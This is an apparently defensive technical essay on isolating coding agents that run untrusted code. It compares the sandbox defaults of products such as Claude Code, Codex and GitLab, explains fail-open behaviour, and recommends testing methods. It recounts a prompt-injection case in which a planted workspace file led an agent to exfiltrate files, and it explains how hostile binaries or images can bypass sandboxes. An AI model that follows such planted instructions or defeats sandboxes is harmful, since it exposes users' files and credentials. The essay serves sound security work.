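People already run hostile binaries routinely in programming contests and malware analysis. In a typical contest, the judging system compiles each entrant's source code, runs the program on fixed inputs under time and memory limits, and compares the output with the right answer. The program needs no network access or secrets, uses only a known set of libraries, and usually finishes within seconds.

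The sensor job is similar to a contest entry, which is why such a strict sandbox suits it. But nobody has a correct table to compare the output with, so a hostile program could return a well-formed table of false readings and none of the steps above would detect it. If the result matters, the agent needs an independent check, such as known readings from a few of the sensors.

A malware analyst typically runs a suspicious program in a dedicated virtual machine, often with imitation internet services so that the program keeps running. The analyst records which files it changes and which addresses it tries to contact, then restores the machine from a clean snapshot. The machine contains nothing valuable, so the program can take full control of it without doing much harm. The analyst wants to know how the program behaves and seldom needs its output for anything else.

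Coding agents break most of these assumptions. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, explains why OpenAI decided against a disposable virtual machine for Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI considered Windows Sandbox, which gives the user a fresh Windows desktop and discards it afterwards. It offered a much stronger boundary than the alternatives, but Codex has to work on the user's actual project with the user's own tools. (It also isn't available on the Home edition of Windows.)

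Agents also need packages. The cloud version of OpenAI's Codex installs them in a setup phase that can use the network and runs before the agent starts. This division is reasonable, but installation scripts can be hostile too, so the setup phase needs its own sandbox. On GitLab's agent platform, a project's setup script runs outside the sandbox, with the access tokens of whoever triggered the job in its environment, according to GitLab's *Security considerations*. A hostile package installed then could read those tokens.

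Credentials are easier to handle. The sensor program needs none. If an agent has to reach a code repository, its key can be kept in a proxy outside the sandbox, as OpenShell does.

Long sessions conflict with the practice of wiping the machine after every run. An agent may keep its notes, settings and workspace for weeks, and Anthropic expects attackers to plant instructions there that the agent reloads each time it starts. The best remedy is to keep the session outside the sandbox and run each unknown binary in a disposable sandbox of its own. These sandboxes can start quickly. Google's Agent Sandbox, an open-source system for Kubernetes, gives each task its own sandbox and can keep a pool of them ready, which cuts the wait to under a second, according to Techzine's *Google introduces Agent Sandbox for Kubernetes*.

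### How today's products compare

If the agent ran the sensor program under Claude Code's default shell sandbox, the result would be very different. The sandbox uses Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandboxing system, on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* lists its defaults:

- The program could read nearly every file on the computer, including the folders that hold SSH and Amazon cloud keys.
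- It would inherit the agent's environment variables and any passwords in them.
- It could write only to the project folder.
- It couldn't contact a new website unless the user approved it.

The binary would also make its system calls directly to the host's kernel, and the agent's model would read whatever the binary printed. Users can block the key folders and remove some credentials from the environment, but they have to know to do so. Anthropic states that the sandbox "is not a complete isolation boundary".

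Anthropic also publishes the underlying software as a separate sandbox runtime, which can wrap the whole agent or any other program. It blocks network access and nearly all writes by default. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* describes the runtime as a beta research preview and warns of a weakness on Linux. The runtime protects certain risky files, such as Git hooks, but lists them only once, at launch, so it doesn't protect hooks in a repository that the program creates later. For kernel-level separation, Anthropic recommends a virtual machine. Docker Sandboxes, a free product, runs Claude Code in a microVM on the developer's own computer.

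Codex has similar defaults. It can read files almost anywhere and write to the workspace, and it has no internet access unless the user allows it. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex uses Seatbelt for sandboxing on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux.

Windows had no equivalent tool that suited Codex, so OpenAI built its own. The first version set environment variables that sent network traffic to a dead address. Programs could ignore them, and Wiesen says this control wasn't designed to withstand adversarial code. The current version runs commands under a separate local user account and blocks that account's outbound traffic with the Windows firewall. A restricted token, which Windows checks on every write, limits where the commands can write. Setup now needs administrator rights, which seems worthwhile because programs can't simply ignore the firewall rule. But the account can still read most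 of what the user can.

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends that developers who run agent-generated code in their own products use isolated machines, such as virtual machines, and allow connections only to approved addresses. This is stricter than what Codex does on a laptop.

Hosted services start from a stronger boundary. Google's Agent Sandbox uses gVisor and supports Kata Containers. Claude Code's cloud sessions run in virtual machines that Anthropic manages, and a separate proxy holds the user's GitHub token.

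| System | Boundary | Default access | Stated purpose | Is a hostile binary in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's shell sandbox | Seatbelt or bubblewrap, on the host's kernel | Reads nearly everything, writes to the project, asks before using a new site | Reduce the harm from misuse, model errors and outside attackers | Not as a complete boundary, according to Anthropic |
| Codex on Linux and macOS | Seatbelt or bubblewrap, on the host's kernel | Reads nearly everything, writes to the workspace, no network | Let the agent work inside enforced limits without constant approval | OpenAI makes no such claim |
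| Codex on Windows | Separate account, restricted token and firewall, on the host's kernel | The same as on Linux and macOS | The same, with stronger network control | Partly, for network access |
| Google's Agent Sandbox | gVisor, or a virtual machine through Kata | Depends on the operator's settings | Limit the effect of vulnerabilities through kernel-level isolation | The boundary suits one |
| Claude Code's cloud sessions | Virtual machine | A default list of permitted sites | Full isolation without the user's own infrastructure | The boundary suits one, but the job needs no network |

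The local products mainly protect against mistakes and steered agents, which are the everyday risks for a developer. None of them should run the sensor program on a machine that matters. The last two systems could run it if the operator removes network access and credentials, but the operator would probably still have to build the strict output parser and the log.

### When the sandbox can't start

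A product's usual isolation boundary gives no protection if the product runs the program without it when something goes wrong. Software that does this "fails open", while software that stops instead "fails closed".

GitLab's agent jobs, which it calls flows, use Anthropic's runtime to create a sandbox. If the runtime is missing or can't create the sandbox, the flow runs anyway by default and a warning appears in the log, according to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*. The network rules don't apply in that case either, so the flow can reach anything its machine can reach. If Claude Code's shell sandbox can't start, Claude Code also shows a warning and runs commands unprotected by default, though one setting makes it refuse to run them.

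A warning is of little use when the binary is hostile, because the program may have finished before anyone reads the log. Whoever supplies the container image can also cause the failure on purpose by leaving out the runtime.

GitLab has since added a setting that makes the job fail if the sandbox is unavailable, and individual projects can't turn it off. But the setting only checks for a command named `srt` inside the job. A project that uses its own image or setup script controls which program has that name, so the check isn't tamper-proof in Anderson's terms, and GitLab warns that it can't guarantee isolation for such projects. GitLab recommends a firewall on the machine that runs the job, and the firewall works whatever the image contains.

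Flynn, an agent runtime written in Go, fails closed for untrusted code. pkg.go.dev's *sandbox* (2026) documents its rules, which assign each piece of code one of three trust levels and each sandbox one of six containment levels. Outside code that nobody can vouch for needs at least a microVM. If the host can't provide one, Flynn returns an error labelled as a policy refusal, so that other software won't treat it as a temporary fault and retry. Flynn assigns the weakest level to any sandbox that doesn't declare its strength. It also refuses to boot an untrusted guest that has network access, no memory limit or a writable host folder.

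Flynn is less strict with everyday commands. If the kernel rejects the default restrictions, Flynn reruns the command without them, giving it the user's ordinary rights outside the project folder. Flynn also treats shell commands written by the model as "semi-trusted", even though such a command may launch a program that the agent has just downloaded. To be safe, Flynn would have to assess the program as well as the command. The project is young and little used, so its rules are more useful as a guide to good design than as proof that the design works.

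Vendors have an understandable reason to fail open, since a sandbox fault can stop paying customers from working. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) reports that in June 2026, flows with the default setup stopped starting because the sandbox's proxy couldn't handle a type of connection they needed. The fallback evidently didn't prevent this outage, because it applies when the sandbox can't start, and here the sandbox started and then blocked something essential. Failing open gives up protection without guaranteeing that the service stays available.

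Cowork better handles a virtual machine that fails to start. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside and left code execution inside. Now, when no code can run, the agent can still talk to the user and help find the fault. In the sensor job, the supervisor would refuse to run the program, and the agent would explain why.

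### Testing the arrangement

Each rule needs a denial test, in which a harmless program tries something forbidden and the tester confirms that the attempt fails. Each denial test also needs a control. If a test program can't connect to a server, the network rule may be working or the server may be down, so the tester should show that the same program can connect from outside the sandbox.

Sandbox tests need to cover unusual settings. Before version 0.0.16, Anthropic's runtime didn't properly enforce its network restrictions if the policy listed no permitted sites, according to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*. A program could then make network requests under what should have been the strictest policy. A tester who permitted one site and checked that the sandbox blocked another would have missed the flaw.

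Testers should also check that the system refuses to run a program when a safeguard is unavailable. For the sensor job, the tester could disable virtualisation, remove the memory controller and fill the log's disk, one at a time. The program shouldn't start in any of these cases. Operators should repeat the tests on every host and after every update.

Denial tests cover only the failures somebody thought of. Fuzzing looks for others by sending a component many malformed inputs and watching for crashes or memory errors. In the sensor job, the components to fuzz are those that receive data from the guest: the imitated disk, the local channel and the table parser. At 1,000 inputs a second, a fuzzer can try about 86 million malformed tables a day.

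Operators should look first at their own code. Anthropic found that the hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp were dependable across its products, but a proxy it had written failed. The proxy let Cowork connect to Anthropic's service because Cowork needs it. Hidden instructions in a workspace file led the agent to upload other files to an attacker's account on that service. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token.

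Fuzzing wouldn't have found that flaw, because nothing crashed and the proxy followed its rules. Outsiders reported both that flaw and the network bug in the runtime. Pirch and colleagues likewise found that several protections failed in the four agent runtimes they tested, even against an attacker with modest abilities. Outside reviewers are worth paying for, and they'll learn more if the operator gives them full control of a guest at the start, because they can then spend their time on the boundary instead of on gaining that control.

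### Scoring a sandbox

A taxonomy that georgebuilds published in March 2026 is meant to make sandboxes comparable. In the post *Agent sandbox taxonomy*, georgebuilds describes scoring each protection on how hard it is to bypass and how finely an operator can adjust it. According to *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, the taxonomy covers seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over the agent's actions, and logging.

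The strength score runs from 0 to 4. The examples here illustrate the scale and aren't the taxonomy's published scores.

| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces the rule | Passwords in environment variables that a program inherits |
| 1 | The program can ignore the rule | The first network control in Codex on Windows |
| 2 | Software enforces it, and the program can't bypass it from inside, but an operator can change it | A proxy with a list of permitted sites |
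| 3 | The kernel enforces it, and nobody can undo it during the run | Landlock rules |
| 4 | The resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox | The sensor job's missing network device |

This scale is useful because it separates rules that a program can ignore from rules that it can't, a distinction that product descriptions often blur. The project has scored 26 products and supplies a test program that operators can run in their own sandboxes. But the project's author inferred nearly all the published scores from documentation, so they wouldn't reflect a bug like the one in Anthropic's runtime.

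The taxonomy also uses its scores to judge whether a system addresses particular threats. Data theft counts as addressed if the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. Cowork would probably have met this standard even before Anthropic fixed Cowork's proxy, because the virtual machine could access only the folders the user had shared, the proxy limited its connections, and the user's credentials stayed outside it. Stolen files still got out through a permitted site. The scores miss this kind of flaw because they measure how firmly a rule is enforced, not whether it permits too much.

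A score of 3 also means less against a hostile binary than it seems to, because it assumes that the kernel is not compromised. None of the seven layers covers what a product does when its sandbox fails to start. The TechRadar piece points out that the taxonomy also doesn't cover what happens after containment fails or how quickly an alarm reaches a person.

Combined products can provide less isolation than their separate scores suggest. The taxonomy's advice is to stack several and take the highest score at each layer. Suppose an operator puts a microVM with an open network connection around a sandbox that enforces its network rules with the guest's kernel. By that method, the combination would score 4 for compute isolation and 3 for the network. But a binary that takes over the guest's kernel can remove the network rules and use the open connection, so the network score should be 0. The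 3 would be justified only if the host enforced the network rules from outside the guest.
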